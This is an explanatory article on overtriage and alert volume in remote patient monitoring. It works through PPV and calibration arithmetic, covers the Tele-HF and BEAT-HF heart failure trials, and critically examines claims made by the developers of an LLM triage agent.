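# Overtriage and Alert Volume in AI-Assisted Remote Patient Monitoring

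## What is triage in remote patient monitoring, and what counts as overtriage?

In remote patient monitoring (RPM), patients take measurements such as weight, blood pressure or blood oxygen at home, and a connected device sends the results to a clinical team. Older trials call it telemonitoring. *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model* (Meda and Brennan-Davies, 2026) lists the usual measurements for each illness: daily weight, blood pressure and heart rate for heart failure; oxygen saturation and breathing rate for chronic lung disease; and glucose for diabetes. Most readings need no response, and a few need one within the hour. Triage means sorting readings by urgency, whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI system does it. Overtriage means rating a reading as more urgent than it is, and undertriage means rating it as less urgent than it is.

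*Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers RPM use in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nearly 1 million enrollees received RPM in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. Payments rose from $15 million in 2019 to $536 million in 2024. About 4,600 medical practices billed for the service routinely, typically for about 70 patients each. Lakhan (2026), in *Public Reporting Completeness of Medicare Remote Monitoring Services*, counted 2.17 million 30-day periods of device supply in 2024, excluding private Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare pays for such a period only if the device collects data on at least 16 days, so those bills alone imply at least 34 million patient-days of readings. High blood pressure is the most common diagnosis.

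The nurse who looks at these readings often works for an outside company, since such vendors run most RPM programmes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS’ proposed remote patient monitoring ban, explained*. Zionts (2026), in *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices*, interviewed Dianne Williams, a patient in rural Georgia whose cuff sends her blood pressure to both her local doctor and a remote nurse who phones her every month. Medicare intends to stop paying for vendor-run monitoring but has postponed the change from January 2027 to 1 January 2029, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*. If the rule takes effect, practices will have to answer the alerts with their own staff or give up the monitoring.

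### From the scale to the nurse's screen

BEAT-HF, a trial at six Californian medical centres, shows how a reading gets from a patient to a nurse. It enrolled people leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up, so sudden weight gain may be an early warning. *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions* (Black, Romano and colleagues, 2014) describes how patients weighed themselves, took their blood pressure and answered three questions about symptoms on a small display each day. The devices sent the results to a wireless pod in the home, which forwarded them over the mobile network to a secure server. Nurses in a central call centre checked the server daily.

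When a reading went beyond a preset limit, a nurse phoned the patient before messaging a doctor, to screen out false readings and judge how ill the patient was. If the values and symptoms met the criteria below, the nurse sent the patient's physician an urgent alert and, where necessary, told the patient to call an ambulance. Nurses also phoned patients who had stopped sending data.

| Measurement | Urgent alert if the patient has symptoms | Urgent alert if the patient has no symptoms |
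|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper number) | Under 90 or over 160 mm Hg | Under 80 or over 170 mm Hg |
| Heart rate | Under 50 or over 100 beats a minute | Under 40 or over 110 beats a minute |
| Weight | Gain of more than 3 lb in a day or 6 lb in a week | No limit listed |

The symptom questions also had trigger answers. The trigger was "yes" for questions about breathlessness, swelling, dizziness, waking short of breath and sleeping propped up, and "much worse" for the last question, which asked how the patient felt compared with yesterday.

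This is a threshold rule: it raises an alert whenever a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The BEAT-HF version is a fairly considerate one, since a systolic pressure of 165 leads to an urgent alert for a patient who feels dizzy and to none for a patient who feels well. Its limits were nevertheless the same for everyone unless a physician changed them. A patient whose pressure normally sits at 175 would cross the line every day. Black and colleagues foresaw this, and warned that a high count of triggers might reflect persistently high or low values, or faulty equipment, as well as severe illness. (The trial found no significant difference in readmissions, as the review *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* reports.)

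An AI system can replace the rule in this path while the devices and staff stay much the same. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a triage agent that the monitoring company AnsibleHealth built and tested on past readings. A large language model receives each new measurement and makes about ten queries to look up the patient's diagnoses, medicines, earlier readings and hospital stays. It then assigns one of four triage levels. "Emergency" requires contact with the patient within 60 minutes, "urgent" requires contact within 24 hours, "monitor" requires a review within 14 days, and "not an issue" requires no action. Readings at the emergency and urgent levels are actionable, and from here on "alert" means a reading that the system has placed at either of those levels. The developers instructed the model not to escalate merely because a patient has a long-standing,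 poorly controlled condition, like the patient whose pressure is always 175.

Programmes differ most in how they respond to alerts. Meda and Brennan-Davies propose three layers: software that handles most of the variation without alerting anybody, nurses who phone patients and follow protocols, and physicians who see only the cases that need a change of treatment or a difficult judgement. Practice is often less orderly. They cite a review of clinic workflows in which staff were frequently unsure who should look at the data, answer the alert or follow it up.

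### Measuring right and wrong decisions

To call a reading overtriaged, a study needs a reference standard for the correct triage level. Trauma medicine, which has studied overtriage for decades, can often base that standard on how severe the injuries turned out to be, whether the patient needed intensive care, and whether the patient died. Home monitoring seldom has so firm a standard. Kim and colleagues had three clinicians grade each of 500 readings and took the majority view. All three chose the same level for only 214 readings, and for 33 they chose three different levels, so the main accuracy analysis left those 33 out. In a study of this kind, "overtriaged" means that the system ranked a reading above the level most clinicians chose, which does not establish that the patient was well.

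Suppose a programme receives 1,000 readings and the reference standard marks 100 of them as actionable. The counts here are invented.

| | Actionable | Not actionable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 90 | 135 | 225 |
| System raises no alert | 10 | 765 | 775 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of actionable readings that the system flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-actionable readings that it does not flag (765 of 900, or 85%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (90 of 225, or 40%). A system with fairly high sensitivity and specificity can thus have a low PPV, and the PPV falls further as actionable readings become rarer.

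Undertriage is the 10 actionable readings that did not trigger an alert. Researchers usually divide them by the 100 actionable readings, which gives 10%, or 1 minus sensitivity. Dividing the same 10 misses by all 1,000 readings gives 1%, which makes the system look much safer.

### What an "overtriage rate" can mean

The 135 unneeded alerts also cause confusion because the overtriage rate can be calculated in two ways. It is 13.5% as a share of all readings and 60% as a share of alerts, and both figures are correct. Someone buying the system might reasonably be pleased with 13.5%, while the nurse using it would find that six in ten phone calls were unnecessary.

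A third version divides the 135 by the 900 non-actionable readings and gives 15%. This is the false positive rate, or 1 minus specificity. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, call it the "classical" definition of overtriage but chose not to use it. At their hospital in Oslo, staff called out the trauma team 4,440 times in seven years, and 2,438 of those patients were not severely injured. Calculating specificity would also have required the number of lightly injured people for whom nobody called the team, a large and ill-defined group whom staff seldom considered for it. Counting them all would have made the overtriage rate look very small. Rehn and colleagues therefore divided by the number of team activations and reported 55%, which is 1 minus PPV.

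The same thing can happen with home readings. Suppose the programme above asked its patients to measure themselves twice as often, and the extra 1,000 readings were all normal and caused no alerts. The overtriage rate per reading would fall from 13.5% to under 7%, and the false positive rate would fall from 15% to about 7%. The nurses would make as many calls as before, and 60% of the alerts would still be unnecessary.

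Trauma researchers have not settled on one definition of overtriage. *Calculating trauma triage precision*, a 2012 study, divides by activations, as Rehn and colleagues do. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, a 2026 test of a Swedish injury-prediction model on Norwegian patients, equates overtriage with the false positive rate. Rehn and colleagues cite an acceptable range of 25% to 50%, based on American College of Surgeons recommendations, and found their 55% of activations too high. The 2026 study also uses the College's recommendations, but applies a recommended level of 35% to the false positive rate. With the same decisions, the invented system would fail if overtriage were measured as a share of alerts (60%) but pass if it were measured as a share of non-actionable readings (15%).

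Sentinel's results show the same gap with real counts. Kim and colleagues report overtriage of 22.5%, with the agent ranking 105 of 467 readings higher than the clinicians' majority did. The agent also produced 144 alerts by ranking readings as emergency or urgent, and 52 of those readings (36%) belonged at neither level. The two rates have different denominators and count different errors, since a reading can move up among the four levels without creating an alert. A shift from "not an issue" to "monitor" only adds a review within two weeks, and a shift from "urgent" to "emergency" only cuts the time allowed for a response from a day to an hour. These two kinds of shift make up the other 53 of the 105 cases. Undertriage can also be measured both ways. The agent ranked 38 of 467 readings (8.1%) too low, and 12 of the 104 actionable readings (11.5%) got no alert.

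The most useful figure for staff may be alert volume, the number of alerts a team receives in a given time or per 1,000 readings, rather than any of these percentages. In the invented example it is 225 per 1,000. Whether that is too many depends on response capacity, the number of alerts the team can handle within the promised time. If a practice has 70 patients, about the median in the Medicare figures, and each sends one reading a day, it gets about 16 alerts daily at the invented rates. Nine or ten of those are unnecessary, but one nurse can probably phone all 16 patients. A vendor watching 7,000 such patients with the same sensitivity, specificity and PPV gets 1,575 alerts daily. At ten minutes each, they take more than 260 hours of work a day, including about 157 hours on patients who needed no call.

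The two kinds of error also harm different people. In the Oslo data, severely injured patients who did not get the trauma team had about 2.3 times the odds of dying within 30 days, after adjustment for injury severity, compared with those who did. The hospital could identify all 219 who did not. Rehn and colleagues wrote that overtriage "does not directly reduce patient safety", but that it uses up staff and money and can reduce ambulance cover. Kim and colleagues think that in home monitoring overtriage "may be equally dangerous at scale". On that view, it harms patients because staff who have handled many unnecessary alerts respond to later ones more slowly or less carefully. A later review can identify a patient whose emergency was missed, but it is much harder to find one whose genuine alert waited too long in a crowded queue, because the records show that the system flagged the reading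 correctly. How many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency therefore depends on how a particular team responds to alerts, as well as on the accuracy of the software.

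## Why does a highly sensitive system still produce mostly false alerts?

In the invented programme above, 100 of every 1,000 readings were actionable and 40% of the alerts were correct. If only 10 in 1,000 had been actionable, fewer than 6% of the same system's alerts would have been correct. Sensitivity measures only the share of actionable readings that trigger an alert, while false alerts come from the other readings, which are usually the great majority in home monitoring.

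### The two formulas

Let N be the number of readings received per day, p the share that are actionable, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity.

1. N × p readings are actionable. The system flags a share Se of them, which makes N·p·Se correct alerts.
2. The system flags a share 1 − Sp of the other N(1 − p) readings, which makes N(1 − p)(1 − Sp) false alerts.
3. The sum of the two is the alert volume:

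Alerts per day = N[p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)]

4. Dividing the correct alerts by this total gives the PPV. N appears above and below the line and cancels:

PPV = p·Se / [p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)]

Because N cancels, the size of a programme affects its alert volume but not its PPV.

Suppose a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity receives 1,000 readings a day, of which 1% are actionable. It would flag 9.5 of the 10 actionable readings and 99 of the 990 others. The first row of the table shows this result, and each later row changes one property of the system.

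| System | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 9.5 | 99 | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 9.9 | 99 | 9.1% |
| Specificity raised to 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16.1% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49.0% |

Raising sensitivity to 99% catches 0.4 more actionable readings a day, or 146 a year. That may well be worth doing, but the nurses would notice no change in their workload. Raising specificity by five points removes about 50 false alerts a day, though even at 99% specificity about half the alerts are false.

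The same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes an 18-year-old student whose donated blood repeatedly tested positive for HIV. The test had almost 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but only about 2 in 10,000 students like her carried the virus, so her chance of being infected after the positive result was about 4%. The paper puts the rate of serious deterioration on general hospital wards at about 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, a warning score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of about two-thirds, and lowering the specificity to 96% reduces the PPV to about one-third.

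### How rare are actionable readings at home?

The proportion of readings that are actionable, p, depends heavily on what counts as actionable. In Kim and colleagues' sample, 22% of readings were actionable, and simple fixed thresholds had a PPV of 40.8%. If only 1% of readings were actionable, those thresholds would have a PPV of about 2.4% at the same sensitivity (98.1%) and specificity (59.2%).

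Counting only hospital admissions for heart failure as events makes p far smaller. Santini, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*, followed 104 people with heart failure whose implanted defibrillators combined readings from several sensors into one daily index. They had 0.15 such admissions per patient-year, or one in roughly 2,400 patient-days. At that rate, a daily check with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce more than 250 false alerts for each correct one.

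The HeartLogic alerts were much rarer than that, at 0.93 per patient-year, and the clinicians judged 60% of them meaningful. MultiSENSE, an earlier study of the same algorithm, reported a PPV of 11.3%. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of a true positive. MultiSENSE counted only hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, whereas Santini and colleagues also counted early symptoms and any alert that led to treatment. The broader definition is reasonable for a system meant to prevent admissions, but it is generous because the clinicians knew about each alert when they decided whether to act.

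The unit of p also matters. If N in the formulas counts readings, p has to be a share of readings. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, tested a deterioration model on cardiac intensive care records divided into five-minute windows. An event followed in 4.4% of the windows but occurred in 23.4% of the hospital stays. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity per window, the rate per window gives a PPV of 30%, while mistakenly using the rate per stay gives 74%.

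### Daily repetition and the patients who keep alerting

Monitoring repeats the test every day, so false alerts accumulate. Suppose a stable patient sends one reading a day. At 90% specificity, each reading has a 10% chance of triggering a false alert, which averages three false alerts in a 30-day month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert that month is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. That chance falls to 79% at 95% specificity and 26% at 99%.

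The errors are not independent, however, because of patients like the one whose pressure is always 175. If a practice has 70 stable patients and a rule flags the same seven every morning and never flags the others, its specificity is 90% and it produces seven false alerts a day, the same average as if the errors were random. But over a month, those seven patients have 30 false alerts each and the other 63 have none. Dependence between errors changes which patients cause the alerts, but not the average volume. It also makes alert volume hard to predict in small programmes, since a practice that happens to enrol 12 such patients will have 12 false alerts a day.

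Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025), in *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, examined a year of home blood pressure monitoring for 174 patients at a Rotterdam hospital. Of these, 25 patients set off 61% of the single-reading alerts that nurses handled by hand and accounted for 45% of all the nurses' actions. Three of the 25 had medical reasons for accepting an unusual value, such as high blood pressure in someone who could not tolerate the drugs. New alert limits for those three would have removed 265 of the 2,025 single-reading alerts.

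Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, found a similar imbalance among 98 people who wore sensors at home in Copenhagen after a hospital stay. Before any filtering, the median patient set off seven alerts a day for fast breathing, but the mean was 17, so a minority of patients produced a large share of these alerts.

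Measuring more often produces more alerts, but the increase is less than proportional. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* (Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues, 2022) applied three sets of alert rules to the records of 76 hospital-at-home patients, using several kinds of smoothing and readings at intervals from 12 hours down to 15 minutes. The same patients produced between 65 and 3,113 alerts, depending on the settings. Under rules that mostly required two or more abnormal vital signs together, taking 48 times as many readings (every 15 minutes instead of every 12 hours) added only 0.9 alerts per patient per day. The increase was small partly because the analysis counted at most one alert per four-hour period, and consecutive readings from one person also tend to be similar.

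A fixed alert rule can create a lot of work for staff over months of monitoring. In *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients*, a trial in people with heart failure or chronic lung disease, each monitored patient generated about 154 alerts over the follow-up period. Staff logged 82% of the alerts without further action, made a phone call for 13% and visited the patient for 3%. Staff had to read even the alerts that led to no action, though these were not necessarily false, since the patient may already have been under treatment for the problem.

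### Choosing a threshold on the ROC curve

Many AI systems produce a score for each reading, and staff or developers choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more actionable readings but also produces more false alerts. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

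Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen actionable reading scores higher than a randomly chosen non-actionable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table applies a high AUROC, 0.93, to the 1,000 daily readings with 1% actionable, assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

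| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | False positive rate | Alerts a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 335 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% | 113 | 7.1% |
| 47% | 1.5% | 20 | 24% |

A team that can answer 20 alerts a day has to accept the last row, where it misses more than half of the actionable readings. At a false positive rate of 2%, any model would produce about 20 false alerts from the 990 non-actionable readings, which already uses up the team's capacity. The usable part of the ROC curve is therefore the strip at the far left, which holds at most 2% of the area. The AUROC mostly reflects thresholds the team could never use, and it does not depend on p, so it is the same whether actionable readings are common or rare.

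A system with a lower AUROC can be the better choice. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative warning scores on a ward. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at 85% sensitivity, a PPV of about 11%, which means 16 alerts a day per 100 patients. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 and, at 70% sensitivity, a PPV of 30%, which they report as six alerts a day, though the formula gives closer to five. At two deteriorations a day per 100 patients, the first score detects one extra case roughly every three days but produces about ten more alerts every day. They recommend reporting sensitivity for each plausible threshold together with the PPV or the expected number of alerts. They also warn against setting the alert volume too low, because staff who hardly ever receive an alert forget how to respond to one.

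Two hospital studies show how many more false alerts come with catching more events. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, adding a second trigger on a 24-bed ward for older patients, an alert for any single very abnormal vital sign, would catch about one more event over ten days but produce about 14 more alerts, 13 of them false. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, which covered surgical patients, limits on single vital signs from wearable sensors caught all 15 complications but produced two alerts per patient a day, 84% of them false. A points score based on nurses' own measurements caught at most 40% of the complications. Raising its threshold from one point to five cut the alerts from 0.6 to 0.1 per patient a day, but the score then caught only 27% of the complications, and 54% of the remaining alerts were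 still false. These percentages are rough because there were only 15 complications.

### Calibration, and moving a model from hospital to home

If a model expresses its score as a probability, a threshold such as "phone anyone whose risk of deterioration is above 20%" makes sense only if the model is well calibrated. Among patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 performance measures, treats ranking, calibration and clinical utility, which includes net benefit, as separate domains.

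*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from heart disease prevention. Researchers tested two British models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients and found almost identical AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206. The second overestimated risk, so many of the men it placed above 20% had a true risk below that.

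Van Calster and colleagues explain that a model built where events are common may overestimate risk where they are rarer. The error can be calculated if the two places differ only in the proportion of readings that are actionable, and not in what actionable and non-actionable readings look like. The correct odds at the new site are then the model's odds multiplied by the new site's odds of an event and divided by the old site's. If 10% of readings were actionable in the hospital and 1% are at home, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so the model's odds should be divided by 11. A reading that the model rates at 20% (odds of 0.25) has a true risk at home of about 2%. To phone only people whose true risk exceeds 20%, the team would have to raise the model's threshold to about 73%.

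A hospital model used at home produces a larger share of false alerts because the condition is rarer there, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it raises fewer alerts per 1,000 readings at home (about 109) than in the hospital (185). But about half of the hospital alerts are correct, compared with fewer than one in ten at home, so nurses phone many people whose risk is far below the level that was supposed to justify a call. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which studied 30 medical imaging tasks, found that such changes in prevalence damaged both calibration and decision thresholds. It recommends estimating how common the condition is at the new site, then recalibrating, resetting the threshold and choosing performance measures to match.

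*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a released model that screens electrocardiograms for heart disease. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the model's average predicted risk was 40%, although only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.78. Adjusting for how common each condition had been in the training data largely removed the overestimate. The model's probabilities were nearly as far off on its developers' own test data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the error, and a buyer cannot assume that a model's probabilities were accurate even before the model was moved.

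Home monitoring may also lower specificity, which the simple correction assumes is fixed. Sigvardt and colleagues point out that people at home move more and wear their devices less consistently than people in a hospital bed, which creates false readings. A poorly chosen threshold can instead cause too few alerts. When Boulanger applied a preset threshold of 0.72 to intensive care data where about 0.15 suited the scores, the system hardly ever alerted, though its ranking and calibration were sound. He concludes that every site has to derive its threshold from its own outcomes.

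A small practice may be unable to draw a precise calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If the event is a hospital admission for heart failure, a practice with 70 patients would need about 19 years to collect 200 patients with the event, at the rate Santini and colleagues observed.

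## Did Tele-HF and BEAT-HF fail because of too many alerts?

Writers on home monitoring often cite two American trials, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, as proof that false alerts can make it fail. The trials together enrolled 3,090 people who were in hospital with heart failure or had recently left it. In both trials, the monitored patients returned to hospital about as often as the others. Kim and colleagues, who built the Sentinel agent, write that the trials failed because "data floods overwhelmed clinical staff". Both research teams counted their alerts, but neither measured how quickly staff responded, how many alerts they ignored or whether they grew tired of them. Kim and colleagues' explanation is therefore an inference from the alert counts and the disappointing results.

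### Tele-HF: a recorded voice and a weekday review

Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010), in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, recruited 1,653 patients who had been in hospital for heart failure within the previous 30 days. The patients came from 33 cardiology practices, which the researchers had chosen partly for their enthusiasm. Half received usual care. The other half were to phone an automated system every day and answer recorded questions about their symptoms on the keypad. They also typed in their weight as a whole number, usually at the end of the call, according to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, a later analysis of the trial's data.

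Certain answers triggered a "variance", the trial's word for an alert. Site coordinators reviewed the data only on weekdays, excluding holidays. The researchers told patients to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent. The protocol required each practice to contact every patient with a variance and document its response. Every two to three weeks, staff at Yale University checked those records and contacted any practice that had left a variance undocumented.

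After 180 days, 52.3% of the telemonitored patients and 51.5% of the usual-care patients had died or returned to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 percentage points in favour of monitoring to 5.6 points against it. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a relative reduction of 15%, or nearly 8 points, and the interval makes a benefit that large very unlikely. Rates of readmission for heart failure (27.5% with monitoring, 27.0% with usual care) and death (11.1% and 11.4%) were also similar.

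The system generated 29,163 variances. The median patient had 21, but the mean was 35 because a quarter of the patients had 54 or more. About 14% of the telemonitored group never phoned the system. Among those who did, the share phoning at least three times a week fell from 90.2% in the first week to 55.1% in week 26, when about 47% of everyone assigned to monitoring was phoning that often.

### BEAT-HF: the same result with nurses and wireless devices

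Black and colleagues planned BEAT-HF as a three-arm trial, with one arm receiving an adapted version of the Tele-HF system, but redesigned the trial after Tele-HF's result. In addition to the wireless devices and the call centre, the new design gave patients teaching from a nurse before they left hospital and nine scheduled coaching calls over six months, generally from the same nurse.

*Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) found that, among 1,437 patients, 50.8% of the monitored group and 49.2% of the usual-care group were readmitted within 180 days. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.20), so a reduction of about a tenth remains possible.

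| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 61 | 73 |
| How readings arrived | Patient phoned an automated system | Wireless scale and blood pressure cuff |
| Who reviewed them | Each practice's coordinator, on weekdays | Nurses in one call centre, daily |
| Main outcome at 180 days, monitored against usual care | Death or readmission: 52.3% against 51.5% | Readmission: 50.8% against 49.2% |
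| Alerts | 29,163 variances | 18,531 threshold crossings |
| Median per patient (middle half of patients) | 21 (5 to 54) | 22 (8 to 48) |
| Mean per patient assigned to monitoring | 35 | 26 |
| Alerts a day per 100 patients assigned | About 20 | About 14 |
| Patients who never used the system | 14% | 17% |

The daily rates in the table average the alerts over 180 days for every patient, without subtracting days lost to death or hospital stays. BEAT-HF recorded 18,531 threshold crossings in 221,211 observations, a rate of 8.4%.

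One secondary result seemed to favour monitoring. Within 30 days, 24 monitored patients (3.4%) had died, compared with 39 usual-care patients (5.4%), a difference that was statistically significant only after adjustment for patient characteristics. Ong and colleagues found that deaths in hospital after randomisation accounted for the difference. Nurses had enrolled patients before discharge, so home monitoring is unlikely to have caused it. By 180 days, the difference in deaths was no longer significant. The paper also reports a significant difference in quality of life at 180 days, but its text and table contradict each other on which group scored better.

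The paper also describes adherence inconsistently. Its results section gives telemonitoring adherence as 55.4% of days in the first 30 days and 51.7% at 180 days, but its discussion section describes the 55.4% as the share of patients who were more than 50% adherent. The second reading fits the counts, since 396 of the 715 monitored patients make 55.4% and 370 make 51.7%. On the same reading, the share of patients who completed more than half of their coaching calls rose from 61.4% to 68.0%. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, a later review, gives the monitored group's adherence simply as 51.7%.

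### How heavy was the alert load?

In BEAT-HF, one call centre handled every threshold crossing. The trial monitored patients from October 2011 until about March 2014, or roughly 900 days, so the crossings averaged 21 a day. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about three and a half hours of nursing time daily, and coaching added about four calls a day. Ong and colleagues list five nurses who worked with patients after discharge.

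The 33 practices in Tele-HF received about 880 variances each. Enrolment ran from 2006 through 2009, so the average practice had at most about one variance a day. A practice with 50 patients on the system at once would have had about ten a day, or 14 per working day, since nobody reviewed the data at weekends. Each question had its own trigger answers, so one call from a patient could produce several variances, which the practice could deal with together in one call back.

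Some practices may well have struggled, since some weeks may have been busier than the average and coordinators may have had little time for the trial. Neither paper reports how long an alert took to handle. But the average loads are far below the 1,575 alerts a day that the hypothetical vendor with 7,000 patients had to answer, and closer to the 16 a day in the 70-patient practice, which one nurse could probably manage.

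If alert volume had overwhelmed staff, monitoring should have worked less well in practices with many patients. Chaudhry and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect between practices that enrolled at least 100 patients and those that enrolled fewer. This is weak evidence because they did not report how many staff each practice had, so a large practice may have had no more alerts per staff member than a small one.

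Kim and colleagues warn that an AI system that flagged half of all readings would recreate "the exact data flood" of the two trials. BEAT-HF's rule flagged 8.4% of observations, while Sentinel classified 144 of 467 readings (31%) as emergency or urgent. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because BEAT-HF counted each vital sign and symptom answer separately and Sentinel's patients had different illnesses. Still, if BEAT-HF's 8.4% counts as a flood, Sentinel's 31% seems to count as one too.

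### What did the staff do with the alerts?

The most direct evidence on Tele-HF comes from a 2010 interview on the cardiology website CardioExchange, *"Phone It In" Heart-Failure Monitoring Offers No Advantage Over Usual Care*. CardioExchange editor Anju Nohria asked Sarwat Chaudhry, the trial's first author, how often physicians attended to variances and how often they changed treatment because of one. Chaudhry replied that the information was "being carefully considered in a timely manner", and pointed to the documentation and the regular checks on it. But Chaudhry could give no figures, because physicians had not recorded their responses systematically.

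This answer counts against the alert-flood explanation, though less strongly than a measurement would. A check every two to three weeks can find a variance that nobody documented, but it cannot easily show how soon a coordinator phoned the patient or whether the twentieth call was as careful as the first. Chaudhry also had reason to defend how the practices had carried out the trial.

BEAT-HF came closer to collecting the necessary data. Black and colleagues planned to record the calls that readings triggered, using transmission reports and the call centre's notes. Ong and colleagues published the numbers of threshold crossings and completed coaching calls, but not how many crossings led to a call, how long patients waited for one, or how many urgent alerts reached a physician. *Remote Patient Monitoring*, which Ong co-wrote with Lee, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, had already pointed out how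 little research had examined the cost of staff time.

The BEAT-HF protocol records one unplanned demand on the staff. Black and colleagues wrote that faulty connections took more time than expected and led to home visits and extra contacts between nurses and some patients. The modem needed a landline, which many households no longer had. The staff may therefore have been overworked, but the documented cause of the extra work was equipment.

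### Where the alert-flood explanation comes from

The trial teams did not directly blame the number of alerts. Ong and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for Tele-HF's failure, including the "handling of values that exceeded threshold variables", which concerns what staff did with alerts more than how many they received. BEAT-HF partly addressed this problem by having nurses screen out false readings before anyone contacted a physician. Readmissions still did not fall, which is some evidence that poor handling was not the main obstacle, but BEAT-HF changed too many things at once to test any one of them separately.

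*Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients*, a 2021 review, could easily lead readers to infer that too many alerts caused Tele-HF's lack of benefit. It states that devices produce too many false alarms for caregivers to sort through, and cites a pilot programme in which clinicians confirmed only 10 of 1,094 alerts as clinically significant. It then discusses Tele-HF's lack of benefit, but the pilot was a different programme.

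Kim and colleagues explicitly blame alert volume in their abstract, although their introduction lists five weaknesses of the early trials, including poor adherence and the lack of a response protocol. To support the claim that threshold alerts reach unsustainable volumes, they cite the Tele-HF and BEAT-HF papers, neither of which describes its alert volume as unsustainable. Their other evidence on alert fatigue comes from intensive care alarms, a remote blood pressure programme, and software prompts about patients with kidney disease. These sources make fatigue a plausible risk for home monitoring, but they cannot show that it occurred in Tele-HF or BEAT-HF. All 11 authors list an affiliation with AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel, so they have a commercial interest in attributing the failures to a problem that a better filter would solve.

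Kim and colleagues also alter the meaning of a sentence from BEAT-HF. Ong and colleagues wrote that changes in weight and symptoms "may not provide adequate warning of impending decompensation" (a sudden worsening of heart failure). Kim and colleagues quote this but add "without clinical context" outside the quotation marks, a qualification that is not in the original. The added phrase suggests that a system with access to the patient's records could make these changes an adequate warning, whereas Ong and colleagues doubted the signal itself.

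### Was usual care already good?

Ong and colleagues offer a different reason for BEAT-HF's result. Medicare was about to penalise hospitals with many readmissions, so all six medical centres had already started programmes to prevent them. Usual care included thorough teaching before discharge and often a follow-up phone call. Monitoring had to improve on that care. They suggest monitoring might do more for patients whom such programmes had not yet reached.

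The explanation does not extend easily to Tele-HF. Chaudhry told CardioExchange that usual-care patients typically had no nurse-led heart failure programme, that clinicians did not contact them proactively, and that they phoned their physicians when they felt the need. Most were already taking the standard drugs, though, since 79% of all trial patients had a prescription for a beta-blocker.

Usual care in BEAT-HF left room for improvement. Black and colleagues had based the trial's size on a readmission rate of 38% in the usual-care group, but the actual rate was 49.2%. Monitoring may not have been able to prevent some of those readmissions. In Tele-HF, only 227 of the 407 monitored patients who returned to hospital did so for heart failure.

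### Did too few patients send their readings?

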